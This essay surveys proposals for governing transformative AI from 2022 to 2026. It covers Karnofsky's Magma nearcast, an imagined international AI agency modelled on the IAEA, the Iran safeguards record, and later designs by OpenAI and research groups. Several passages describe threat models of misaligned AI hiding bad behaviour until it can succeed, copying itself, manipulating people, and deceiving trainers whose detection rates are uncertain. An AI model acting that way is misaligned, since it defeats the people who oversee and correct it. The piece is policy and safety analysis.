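# International AI agencies and governments in plans for transformative AI, 2022 to 2026

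## Nearcasts, the deployment problem and the nuclear model

Since 2022, researchers have written detailed plans and scenarios for the arrival of AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. These plans repeatedly need somebody outside the AI companies to know which projects are becoming dangerous, and somebody to stop them. In September 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave much of that work to a hypothetical international agency. In the plans and scenarios of 2024 to 2026, governments mostly do it themselves.

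### Transformative AI and superintelligence

*Transformative AI* is the usual name for AI on this scale. Karnofsky's 2016 post *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defined it roughly as future AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky meant the term to be broader than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". Because the definition is based on effects, a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities, provided that it changed the world enough.

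Most newcomers take "transformative AI" to mean something much smaller than intended. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blamed talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. To show the scale he had in mind, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of AI causing a change on that scale by 2036 at 10% or more, a view Muehlhauser called very contentious.

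*Superintelligence*, the more demanding idea, is AI that is better than the best humans at essentially every task, and also faster and cheaper. In the month-by-month scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), AIs go within a single year from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans at everything. The difference matters for policy because a government could try to hold back superintelligence while allowing a good deal of transformative AI.

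### Why Karnofsky used a nearcast

Karnofsky believed that AI could make this the most important century ever, but he found it hard to recommend almost anything, because so many actions that help under one theory of the future do harm under another. People who mainly fear a careless developer want everyone to slow down, while people who mainly fear that the wrong country or company will develop transformative AI first want the right one to hurry. To choose between them, he needed to know things like how serious the threat is from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such questions are nearly impossible to answer about a technology that may be an unknown number of decades away.

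In a *nearcast*, the analyst tries to answer the key strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives very soon, or in a world otherwise much like today's. Karnofsky adapted the word from "nowcasting". The news site FiveThirtyEight's Now-Cast, for example, projected who would win an election held that day, which is easier than projecting the winner of the actual election.

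Karnofsky expected a few benefits from nearcasting, all of which he called speculative. Once analysts know what the best actions would be in a world like the present one, they can ask which expected differences would change the answer. Worlds in which transformative AI comes early also leave the least time to react, so thinking ahead is most useful there. Analysts can also repeat the exercise every few years to see how the advice changes. Karnofsky would not call this a good feedback loop, but he saw some appeal in it because the field has hardly any.

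That last benefit is a good reason to compare the plans of 2022 with those of 2026, but the comparison needs some care because the later works differ in purpose. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027* and said it was not a recommendation. Their organisation's next scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), is a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore thought something like the official takeover of a company in *AI 2027* was plausible, whereas the AI Futures Project wants governments to act as they do in *AI 2040*.

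Karnofsky largely accepted the obvious objection to nearcasting, that people are bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some ways in hindsight, and he thought its conclusions deserved far less trust than those of good natural science. But he argued that the evidence for a bad track record is thinner than critics suppose, partly because earlier futurists seldom attached numerical probabilities to their predictions. This seems a fair defence of trying, but it gives readers little reason to trust the details. He made a similar distinction himself, noting that forecasters can predict that the climate will warm over the coming decades but not whether it will rain on a given day a few weeks away. A nearcaster has to judge which parts of a scenario are predictable in the way the climate is.

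### Magma's predicament

The nearcast in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) centres on Magma, an invented AI company whose name comes from an analysis by Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think that it can develop transformative AI within a year. It also has more than six months, but less than two years, to take special safety measures before there is much chance of anyone else deploying transformative AI. This lead might come from money, algorithms or talent, or from rivals being about as cautious as Magma.

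Magma would build its system with what Cotra called human feedback on diverse tasks. Roughly, people give the AI a thumbs up or thumbs down depending on whether they approve of what it did, over a very broad range of tasks, until it becomes extremely good at earning approval. Otherwise the world looks much as it did in 2022. Researchers still can't say much about what goes on inside a model. AI has many new commercial uses, but economic growth has not passed 30% a year, very roughly ten times the normal global rate.

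Karnofsky noted that these assumptions fit together awkwardly, because a world that is still ordinary months before transformative AI would have to change extremely fast. He expected the real transition to be slower, though much faster than most people imagine. He kept the assumption of very fast change because a single large decision about whether to deploy a very powerful system is easier to think through than a small decision that follows many others.

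Magma has reason not to simply build its AI and sell it. For the purposes of the nearcast, Karnofsky accepted Cotra's argument that the most straightforward training would produce systems that try to overpower humanity by force, and that their developers would struggle to detect this. If Magma penalised bad behaviour whenever it appeared and trusted the system once the bad behaviour stopped, it might have taught the system to wait until bad behaviour would succeed.

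This leaves Magma with the *deployment problem* of deciding how and when to build and deploy powerful AI while unsure how safe it is and how close others are to deploying their own. Karnofsky split the problem into two risks.

- **Action risk** is the risk that Magma itself causes the catastrophe. It trains very powerful systems, sets them to making money or curing cancer, and has unwittingly given them some other goal. Once they find a way to disempower humans, they take it. They might not need much of an opening. With free access to the internet, such a system could exploit security holes, copy itself until its numbers rivalled the human population, and manipulate people into helping it.
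- **Inaction risk** is the risk that Magma refuses to build anything so dangerous and someone else goes ahead. Any developer willing to deploy when Magma won't may well be less careful than Magma, so the world could end up worse off for Magma's restraint.

Whether Magma should deploy therefore depends on how the chance that its own system causes a catastrophe compares with the chance that someone else's does if Magma waits. Magma's staff can at least study the first risk by testing their systems. The second depends on how many other developers there are, how far along they are and how careful they are. Magma can't see inside their laboratories, and it has a motive to think badly of them because that strengthens its own case for deploying. Karnofsky could imagine situations in which Magma should take a real risk of deploying catastrophically misaligned AI instead of standing by while others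 deployed theirs. But he wanted this to be a last resort with a high bar, since any actor will tend to think that the world is better off if it moves first.

A serious weakness of the argument from inaction risk is that every leading company can make it about the others at the same time, and an outsider cannot tell from the argument which company is right.

Magma can reduce inaction risk somewhat on its own. Karnofsky hoped that safe and powerful systems could patch security holes before misaligned ones exploited them, speed up alignment research, and help companies and governments design ways to monitor one another while protecting trade secrets as far as possible. Only the last of these directly concerns what other developers are doing, and a company has no authority to inspect its competitors or order them to stop. If another body could reliably do both, inaction risk would shrink and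 Magma could wait longer. In his next piece, Karnofsky added such a body, the International AI Agency (IAIA), which could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed agency.

### How the nuclear agency works

Karnofsky took the name from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN nuclear watchdog in Vienna and the usual model for an agency of this kind. Its founding statute, which opened for signature in October 1956, gives it a slightly odd pair of jobs: to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that the help it gives does not serve any military purpose. States can turn to the agency for nuclear material, equipment and expertise, and they accept *safeguards*, or checks, on what they receive.

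Safeguards are a form of *verification*, a way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. Nuclear safeguards are largely accountancy. A state keeps operating records of its nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors compare these with what they find on site to judge whether the state is complying. Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose work involves the safeguarded material or equipment. Officials of the inspected state may accompany the inspectors but may not delay or impede them.

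Under its Statute, however, the IAEA can apply safeguards only to its own projects or where states request them. Most countries must accept inspections under a separate agreement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) explains that Article III of the treaty requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards.

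Decisions about breaches belong to the Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit. The outgoing Board chooses some of them for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference, where every member state has a vote, elects another 22. Each governor has one vote and a simple majority settles most questions, so no country on the Board has a veto. When inspectors find a breach, the procedure in Article XII runs as follows:

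1. The inspectors report it to the Director General, who heads the staff and passes the report to the Board.
2. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred, and if so calls on the state to put it right at once.
3. The Board reports the non-compliance to all members of the agency, and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.
4. If the state does not correct matters within a reasonable time, the Board may cut back or suspend the agency's help and ask for its materials back. For persistent violations the General Conference may also suspend the state's membership rights, by a two-thirds vote.

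The Board can take the later steps one after another or together, according to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, an article about this procedure. The agency's own power to punish goes no further than step 4, in which it can withdraw assistance and privileges. This means little to a state that no longer wants them. The agency cannot impose trade sanctions or use force, and relies on other states to do so, either through the Security Council or on their own.

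### Iran, 2006 and 2026

Iran has been through this procedure twice, with very different results. In 2006 the Board reported it to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain activities and, when it did not, imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

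The second time, the process was slower and then stalled. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites that the agency had spent years investigating. The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined in. The Board did not vote to report the breach to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after finding it. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions; Russia, China and Niger voted against (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei 2026) described the move as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any Council action. Eight days after the vote, Russia and China used their vetoes to end the UN expert panel that monitored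 sanctions on Iran, although eleven of the Council's fifteen members wanted to keep it (Anadolu 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*).

The IAEA estimated that before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran can say how much of it survives, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran has let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but has kept them out of the bombed ones. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA told the Board that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", and its president offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Murphy reports that the United States, Britain, France and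 Germany were still pressing Iran to open the sites on 19 November 2026.

The Statute gave the Board the same powers in both cases, but the permanent members of the Security Council were willing to act on its report in 2006, and two of them were not in 2026. The agency had found the unexplained traces and had a figure for the stockpile before the bombing began, so inspection did not simply fail. But the agency could not keep its access once Iran had been attacked and no longer wished to cooperate. Iran is about the hardest case for safeguards, so it is a poor basis for judging the whole system, but the builders of a dangerous AI project might well be a hard case too.

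Plans for transformative AI therefore need someone to monitor the projects and someone able to stop a dangerous one, and these can be different bodies. Between 2022 and 2026, planners changed their minds about who should fill these roles. Their choice also affects everyone else, starting with a company in Magma's position, which has to decide whether it can safely wait.

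## What the imagined agency was to do, 2022

The International AI Agency that Karnofsky imagined in September 2022 would track every project that might produce transformative AI and act to censure or shut down the dangerous ones, neither of which Magma can do itself. It would also do work better suited to a neutral body than to a company, such as passing safety knowledge between competitors.

Karnofsky found the IAIA harder to describe than Magma because nothing like it existed, and he described it in less detail. He kept to these two actors for simplicity, and thought readers could mostly infer from them what other companies and governments should do.

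### The agency's work in three phases

Karnofsky divided the story into phases and expected the boundaries between them to be fuzzy. Phase 1 runs until Magma has AI that is transformative and reliably aligned. In Phase 2, Magma has such AI, but less cautious developers may still deploy something dangerous. Phase 3 begins when there is very little risk of anyone deploying misaligned AI, and the main dangers come from what people do with AI that obeys them.

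During Phase 1 the IAIA mostly gathers information. Ideally it knows the state of every major AI project, how close each is to transformative AI, and what safety tests each has run. It also watches for AI that at first would only speed up AI research, since transformative AI could follow soon after.

If a project worries the agency, the agency starts with private discussions and public statements. It can endorse careful companies, which helps them recruit and might lead big suppliers of computing power to favour them. When a company refuses audits or skimps on safety, the IAIA can recommend penalties or a shutdown, or impose them if it has the legal authority. It also looks for deals that would suit both sides. Karnofsky suggested AI chips with features that let outsiders see how heavily the owner was using them, or even switch them off. Rivals could give each other access to these features,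 much as countries let one another make unarmed observation flights over their territory under the Treaty on Open Skies.

Magma works on alignment and protects its systems from hackers. It also seeks deals with its rivals, which could include a merger or giving them shares in Magma so that they gain from its success. And it produces what Karnofsky called public goods, such as demonstrations of AI systems manipulating their supervisors and evidence about which alignment methods work. The IAIA passes these on, runs training courses and presses every developer to improve its security. Karnofsky summarized the agency's role as getting other AI projects to act like Magma.

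But sharing knowledge can backfire. A demonstration that an AI can manipulate people warns other developers, but it also shows them how capable AI has become, and some of them will want to catch up. The worst thing to leak would be the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which are nearly all that anyone needs to run it. A reckless developer with Magma's weights could deploy Magma's unaligned system without much effort. So Karnofsky wanted the company and the agency to publish some information, give some only to cautious developers, and keep the rest secret. He left open how anyone would decide which developers count as cautious, which is a large gap because the decision would also determine who gets commercially valuable knowledge.

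In Phase 2 the agency has much better tools. Karnofsky sketched a rule requiring any system above a certain capability level, which he left unspecified, to do at least as well on alignment tests as it would if its developers had used the best known techniques. The rule is attractive because the standard rises as techniques improve, without renegotiation.

The IAIA might also require security audits, including of government bodies, and use advanced AI to find vulnerabilities to patch. With enough authority, it could require "monitor AIs" that look for misaligned systems and perhaps obstruct them. It could use aligned AI to check that developers were keeping their agreements. States would have a reason to cooperate if Magma's products could be limited to those that let the IAIA monitor projects on their territory and shut them down where necessary. The nuclear agency offers states a similar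 bargain.

Karnofsky hoped that cautious developers would release safe systems early, attract money and customers because people trusted them, and use those systems to build better ones and stay ahead. He gave several reasons this might fail. Alignment may become harder as systems improve. Attack may be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems could do catastrophic damage even if the safe ones had several times the resources. Reckless developers might also outspend cautious ones. In any of these cases, the agency would have to stop nearly every dangerous deployment in the world, and its ordinary tools wouldn't be enough.

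Karnofsky wrote that by Phase 3 the world may look very unfamiliar, and several powers might be making credible attempts at permanent global dominance. If the IAIA's mandate went beyond misalignment, it might then try to broker a peaceful, enforceable settlement, perhaps with different powers governing different parts of the world. Magma might back whichever coalition it thought best and lobby it to govern well. This could put Magma in conflict with the IAIA, which shouldn't have its closest ally supporting one side while it mediates. He also described a calmer version, in which governments mostly respect one another's borders as they do today. He generally avoided proposing a new world order because he wanted a goal that many parties could accept.

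### What powers it would have

The IAIA's powers depend on whether it is a private nonprofit or a body with legal authority.

| Task | Private nonprofit | Body with legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI projects | Only with the companies' permission and help | Can enforce monitoring |
| Safety measures and audits | Encourages them and endorses companies that comply | Can require them |
| Penalising or closing a project | Recommends it | Can order it, if its mandate goes that far |
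| Suppressing dangerous AI worldwide | Recommends that governments do it | May authorise or require governments to do it |

Governments carry out the task in the last row whatever form the agency takes. Karnofsky thought that Magma or the IAIA might come to believe, in Phase 1 or Phase 2, that only worldwide suppression of AI would be enough. The IAIA might then call on governments to suppress it "by any means necessary", including cyberattacks and a credible threat of military intervention. He cited nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and ozone-damaging chlorofluorocarbons as precedents for suppressing a technology. Magma could make the same appeal, though presumably with less influence.

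Such an appeal could easily make things worse, because a government that hears AI is about to become powerful enough to threaten everyone may decide to deploy the most advanced AI it can before its rivals do. Karnofsky therefore wanted whoever made the appeal to already have strong relationships with the government.

For most of the discussion he pictured the IAIA as a flexible body whose "central tool is its informal legitimacy", without a formal scheme in which particular events trigger particular responses. He imagined that it had attracted excellent people and argued well for its recommendations, and that governments commonly felt they should follow them by default. Official recognition could speed things up. For example, the US Congress might authorise the president in advance to act on a formal IAIA recommendation.

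The IAEA, by contrast, follows a written procedure that runs from the inspectors to the Board of Governors and then to the Security Council. Everyone knows beforehand what counts as a breach, which makes it harder to go easy on a friend. The procedure doesn't guarantee speed. The Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but didn't report it until September 2026. Karnofsky's flexible agency might well be faster on a technology that changes every few months, but this kind of legitimacy takes years to earn, and one badly wrong warning could destroy it.

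### Members, votes, money and access

Karnofsky did not say who would belong to the IAIA, who would appoint its head, how it would vote or who would fund it. These omissions are forgivable in such an abstract sketch, and a small nonprofit that publishes assessments can do without member states. The omissions matter more as the agency's requests become more serious. Governments asked to threaten war over a data centre will want to know who made the decision and whether they had any say in it. An agency funded by AI companies, or by one government, will also struggle to look neutral.

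Access is the hardest gap to fill. Karnofsky acknowledged that monitoring could face major political, logistical and technological challenges, and left them for the agency to work on. If the IAIA relies on permission, the companies that agree will tend to be the careful ones, but Magma most needs to know about the others. Endorsements help a little, because refusing inspection would make it harder for a company to compete for staff and computing power. They would matter much less to a secret state-funded project. Even a treaty-backed IAIA would need a way to deal with states that never joined, or that shut inspectors out as Iran did after the strikes on its nuclear sites.

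The agency also has no agreed way to tell how dangerous a system is. Nuclear inspectors can compare a state's records with the uranium they find on site, but nobody in 2022 could check a model's intentions in a comparable way. Karnofsky named this problem as one of the first to work on.

### If Magma or the agency is not a good actor

The analysis assumes that Magma and the IAIA are both "good actors", meaning that each does what it can for humanity's long-run benefit, and that each sees the other this way. Karnofsky called this setup relatively rosy. He chose it so that he could describe many strategies that might be possible. If relations were worse, he expected Magma to approach the agency carefully and stick to actions it could take alone. The IAIA might even act against Magma.

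Karnofsky's plan depends on the assumption more than this suggests, especially in Phase 2. Magma would supply much of the technology the agency uses to police Magma's competitors, and perhaps "advisor AI" systems that identify the biggest dangers for the agency. Magma's alignment techniques might also set the standard that every other developer has to meet. This would put Magma in a very strong position to hobble its rivals. Its staff could do so without bad intentions if they held the common belief that their own system is safer than the others, which he warned about.

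Suppose, though, that Magma is honest but wrongly concludes that its AI is aligned. The IAIA would then be relying on misaligned systems for the monitoring that should catch the mistake. Using monitors from several developers would help, but those monitors might share a flaw if their developers trained them in similar ways.

The agency could also go wrong. It would be an excellent target for spies because it would know more than anyone else about which projects are ahead and how they got there. Rival governments would also have to believe it was neutral. If Magma were American, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect an agency that ran on Magma's technology and urged the world to shut down projects less careful than Magma. Because the IAIA would rely mainly on informal legitimacy, it would lose most of its power over a country whose leaders distrusted it.

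### What Karnofsky advised in 2022

Karnofsky thought that work toward something like the IAIA should arguably have started already, but he did not think it would be a good idea to push for an actual regulator yet. He wanted people to do the preliminary work first:

- work out how anyone could monitor AI projects globally, including the technology, the logistics and the politics;
- develop ways to judge how powerful an AI system is and how likely it is to be misaligned;
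- train people who can gather information from several AI companies, distil it into something useful, and earn the trust of both companies and governments.

He doubted that an agency with formal authority in particular countries would help before this work was further along.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the nearcast it came from, in which Magma expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. On that timeline, an agency that waited for researchers to invent its methods would not exist when Magma needed it. Part of Karnofsky's answer was that companies would have to do more themselves. Without a strong IAIA, he wrote, they might need to do many unusual things to avoid a race to commercialise, because ordinary competition could produce AI that was safe enough to sell but still eventually catastrophic.

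Much of the rest of his advice therefore went to companies. He said they should build very strong security, including teams that attack the company's own defences, and set up legal arrangements for sharing information with trusted parties, even competitors, without making it public. They should also be able to hold back exciting new capabilities, since publicity might draw reckless developers into the field. On alignment, he thought much depended on whether companies seriously applied methods they already knew about, such as rigorous testing and using some AI systems to check others. He also wanted them to favour useful applications, such as finding security holes and pointing out bad behaviour in other AIs.

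Karnofsky's most optimistic scenarios depended on cautious developers having the most advanced systems, with time to make them safe before anyone else caught up. This is the most contestable part of his advice. A company has to work at the frontier to stay in the lead, and its success may attract competitors that make it harder to be cautious. He described this as a tightrope. In a later post on his blog Cold Takes, he disclosed a personal interest: his wife worked at the AI company Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI, and held equity in both. Readers should know this when judging his argument that careful companies ought to lead, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

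He thought governments might eventually need to regulate AI heavily, but doubted that doing so in 2022 would be productive. People could prepare by analysing policies and working out the details, so that experts in government had something ready if the need arose. He also thought companies should already know which officials would give them a fair hearing if they came to believe that transformative AI was imminent.

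### Lifland and Siegmann's alternative plan

The forecaster Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Charlotte Siegmann replied to the first Magma nearcast, in which Karnofsky asked how the company should align its AI. They understood his plan to be that Magma would align its AI, stop or defend against misaligned AI from others, and deploy its own. In their alternative, Magma would also help other trusted developers align their systems. The leading companies would then sign agreements to deploy whichever AI turned out best aligned, so Magma might never deploy its own. They thought Karnofsky probably wouldn't object, since he himself had argued that people worry too much about who wins.

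Their reason was that alignment is partly a matter of luck, so the company that tries hardest won't always get the best result. Suppose that Firm 1 has a 10% chance of producing a well-aligned AI, and Firm 2, which spends less on safety, has a 4% chance. If Firm 1 tests its system, the system will usually fail, because it was unlikely to be aligned to begin with. For example, if the test is right 80% of the time, the system will fail in 74% of cases, and after a failure the chance that it is aligned drops to about 2.7%. Firm 1 should then prefer to let Firm 2 try, since Firm 2 still has a 4% chance.

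An appendix gives a more formal version, in which each firm's AI has an alignment score *x*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 for Firm 1 and between 0.25 and 1.25 for Firm 2. The value of the future is *x*², so a better-aligned AI is worth disproportionately more. Firm 2's untested AI has an expected value of about 0.65, the average of *x*² over its range. If Firm 1 tests its own AI and finds that the score is within 0.25 of *n*, the expected value is *n*² + 0.02, which is below 0.65 when *n* is less than about 0.79. That happens roughly 30% of the time, and in those cases even Firm 1, the more careful company, should stand aside.

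The numbers are invented, but the argument gives a company a good reason to want a neutral body. Somebody has to compare the two systems, and each firm has a motive to favour its own. Lifland and Siegmann left this to agreements between companies that cooperate without necessarily sharing code or weights, though it would be a natural job for the IAIA. They also worried that prestige would make it hard for anyone to hold back an AI they had built, and suggested making it more prestigious to do so. Their very rough guess was that helping others and negotiating the agreements might take from one month to three years, even in the best 0.5–10% of scenarios.

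Lifland gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI, and Siegmann gave it 56%. After a few months of full-time thought, Lifland's estimate might move within a range of 10–50%, and Siegmann's within 42–78%, by their own reckoning. Both forecasts used the nearcast's favourable assumptions, including that Magma is fairly cautious and has a lead of at least six months.

Part of the gap comes from what each thought Magma had to achieve. Lifland was more than 95% confident that it would eventually need an AI whose values were good enough to be trusted with the whole future. He reached 25% by adding up small chances for separate routes to that goal, the largest being 10% for unforeseen theoretical insights. Siegmann assumed, for simplicity, that AI that does what its operators intend would be enough. She put the chance of getting this without months of extra work at 10–60%,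 and added the chance that AI assistants would help Magma fix the problem otherwise. Both made clear that these are guesses, and the wide ranges are probably more informative than the single figures.

Lifland also doubted that Magma could create a period of low risk lasting very many years, and thought it might extend one by a few years at most, because attack probably has the advantage over defence. If he is right, the IAIA would spend Phase 2 in an emergency and might never get the long settled period in which a monitoring agency could become routine.

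Another of their objections concerns the kind of tests the IAIA would rely on. Karnofsky had suggested that even a small increase in the chance of catching an AI's deception could make deception much less attractive, particularly with heavy penalties for the sorts that are hard to catch. Lifland and Siegmann pointed out that trainers have to know how often they miss it. Trainers who believe they catch half of all cases might double the penalty to compensate. If they really catch 5%, the average penalty is a tenth of what they intended, and an AI that knows this will keep deceiving them. They can't make the penalty enormous, because they will sometimes punish honest behaviour by mistake and the AI may stop doing anything useful. An agency that approved systems based on their alignment tests would face the same uncertainty about how much the tests miss.

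Among the questions they left for others was how Magma's strategy would change if Magma were a government.

### From an agency to governments in the sequels

Karnofsky himself soon gave governments a larger role. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) summarized the September analysis for a wider audience. It compares the deployment problem to a race in which everyone wants to be ahead, but anyone who moves too fast may set off a mine big enough to endanger them all. Karnofsky now divided the world into cautious and incautious actors and hoped that the cautious ones would together have the power to contain the rest. He replaced the IAIA with worldwide monitoring led by states.

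He imagined that this monitoring would grow out of voluntary standards. Researchers would develop reasonable tests for dangerous AI, and the leading companies would promise not to build or deploy any system that failed. Newer companies would feel pressure to do the same, because employees and investors would dislike a refusal. Eventually governments would write similar principles into regulations and enforceable treaties. Governments could also look for dangerous projects abroad, as the United States already does with nuclear weapons projects, without asking permission, and try to stop them with anything from sanctions to military attack.

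This largely solves the IAIA's access problem, since spies don't need a country's permission. But it gives up the neutrality that made the agency attractive. If one country threatens another's AI project and calls it unsafe, the second country has good reason to think the real motive is to stay ahead.

Karnofsky (2023), in *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*, advised companies to help develop safety standards and to decide in advance when and how they would approach the government if they thought they were building something very dangerous. He was happy for them to form relationships with policymakers, but generally did not think they should try to get governments to pay more attention to AI. A commenter, Sam Ward, agreed with almost everything except this last point. Ward thought the technology industry's habit of playing down government involvement had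 been useful against regulation of harmless products but was a poor fit for AI as capable as humans.

Four days later, Karnofsky (2023) explained the reluctance in *How major governments can help with the most important century*. He was nervous about most of the ways governments could get involved at that point, because too little was known about the situations they would face and because they find it much harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense. He also feared that they cared far too much about building powerful AI before other countries did, and too little about the risk that it would endanger everyone at once.

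His main practical suggestion in the Cold Takes post was for each government to invest in intelligence on the state of AI in other countries. A government would need to know if others were close to deploying dangerous systems, and knowing that they weren't could prevent a "premature and paranoid" race. The IAIA would have given Magma the same kind of information about its competitors, but here each government gathers its own. An international agency could show the same findings to both sides, whereas intelligence stays with the country that collected it, so it may calm one government while the other still fears the worst.

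Karnofsky also advised governments to hire people who understood the risks, fund alignment research, help protect AI companies from theft, and keep their options open for future regulation. His advice to governments and companies left the early work on standards mainly to companies and to the outside experts who would design and run the tests. He thought that if regulation came, officials would probably hire those experts and copy what already worked.

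Later in 2023 he went further on enforcement, arguing that the difficulty of agreeing treaties was no reason to dismiss international standards. The United States, he argued, had a record of imposing things on other countries through soft power, threats and cyberwarfare, and could do a great deal of this without a treaty in a high-stakes situation. A general ban on AI development did not seem feasible to him, so he still preferred a conditional rule that developers must stop unless they can show that what they are doing is safe.

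In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky asked what would happen if no strong institution appeared. His earlier success stories had relied on a leading AI company and a standards-and-monitoring organisation making many good choices. He now argued that humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even without surprising breakthroughs or much growth in the research fields devoted to the problem. The first AIs of roughly human ability might be easy to align, in which case aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones and help keep them in check. Or AI might help produce a demonstration of danger convincing enough that policymakers agreed to strict monitoring. A government or coalition with a lead in AI might also use that lead to stop everyone else's development.

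He expected society's handling of AI to look like a "dumpster fire" from up close, as he thought most successful human ventures do. A leaky monitoring regime can still have some value, just as a bed net full of holes still prevents some malaria. This is less reassuring if a single failure is enough to cause the catastrophe, as a single mine is in the minefield analogy.

The sequels also assumed that much of the racing was unwilling. In *Racing through a minefield*, two companies would each love to go slowly but press on because each fears that the other will be less careful, and Karnofsky thought that two countries could end up the same way. Monitoring is very useful to such rivals, because each can slow down once it sees that the other has. By July 2025 he had changed his view, and in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin he strongly rejected the idea that AI developers are in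 a prisoner's dilemma, where all of them wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. If he was right, better information about competitors would do little to slow most developers, and an agency would need real power to stop a project, and would need it much earlier than the 2022 nearcast suggested.

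## Proposals for a real agency and the United Nations response, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, eight months after Karnofsky's nearcast, OpenAI, a company in something like Magma's position, asked for an agency. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence projects. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

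Their international authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as *compute* (computing power). It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and set limits on deployment and rules for security. They gave no number for the threshold, but hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make the idea workable. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the rules the agency might later impose, and individual countries could then require them.

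These are formal powers, whereas Karnofsky had mostly imagined an agency that relied on being respected. The authority would deal only with existential risk and let each country decide matters such as what an AI may say. Developers below the threshold would face no licences or audits. OpenAI judged the risks of existing systems to be similar to those of other internet technologies, so its proposal would have exempted the products it was then selling. The exemption suited OpenAI, though any agency meant for superintelligence needs a cut-off.

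Altman, Brockman and Sutskever considered merging the leading projects under major governments, or agreeing to cap how fast frontier capabilities could grow each year. They rejected stopping development altogether because it would take something like global surveillance and might fail even then. Like Karnofsky, they did not say who would vote or pay.

### Three designs from researchers

Karnofsky gave one agency nearly every job that a company couldn't do. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues divided similar work among four institutions. Their group included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities.

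| Institution | Main job | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement about opportunities and risks | The UN's climate science panel (IPCC) | Little research to draw on, and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | The IAEA and the civil aviation agency | AI changes faster than standards, and states may not join |
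| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Dangerous capabilities may spread along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Bring leading safety researchers together | CERN, the particle physics laboratory | Researchers need access to companies' models, and may do more good inside the companies |

In Karnofsky's plan, Magma has a conflict of interest because it supplies the technology that the agency uses to police Magma's competitors. The Collaborative, as a jointly owned project, could supply that technology instead, and could offer safe AI to states that accept the rules. But Ho and colleagues pointed out that a system good enough to defend against dangerous AI would itself be dangerous in the wrong hands.

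Only the Governance Organization might monitor compliance. Under the mildest form of monitoring, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organization could go further and check whether each country had adopted and enforced good regulations or, further still, look for and inspect large data centers. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive. States would worry that inspectors might pass secrets to an adversary and that other states would cheat.

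Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, tried to avoid the first worry by keeping foreign inspectors out of the companies by default. Their International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, in the way that aviation and shipping bodies check that countries apply common rules. The scheme would work as follows:

1. States agree on minimum safety standards for frontier AI.
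2. Each state's own regulator applies them to the companies on its territory.
3. The organization checks the state's regulation and certifies the state if it is good enough.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and may refuse to sell those jurisdictions AI chips.

The organization could also make the trade rules in step 4 a condition of certification. International punishment usually fails because each country would rather let others bear the cost. Here the penalties would already be in every member's law, so governments would have to act together to avoid imposing them.

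This is clever because it replaces a Security Council vote with customs rules. But a regulator may go easy on a company its government wants to win, and a government that cares more about military power than exports has less to lose. Trager and colleagues also limited the scheme to civilian AI, which excluded anything built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes. They expected the serious risks to appear first in the private sector, and thought arms control would be slower. If governments took over the leading projects, the most dangerous ones would be outside the scheme.

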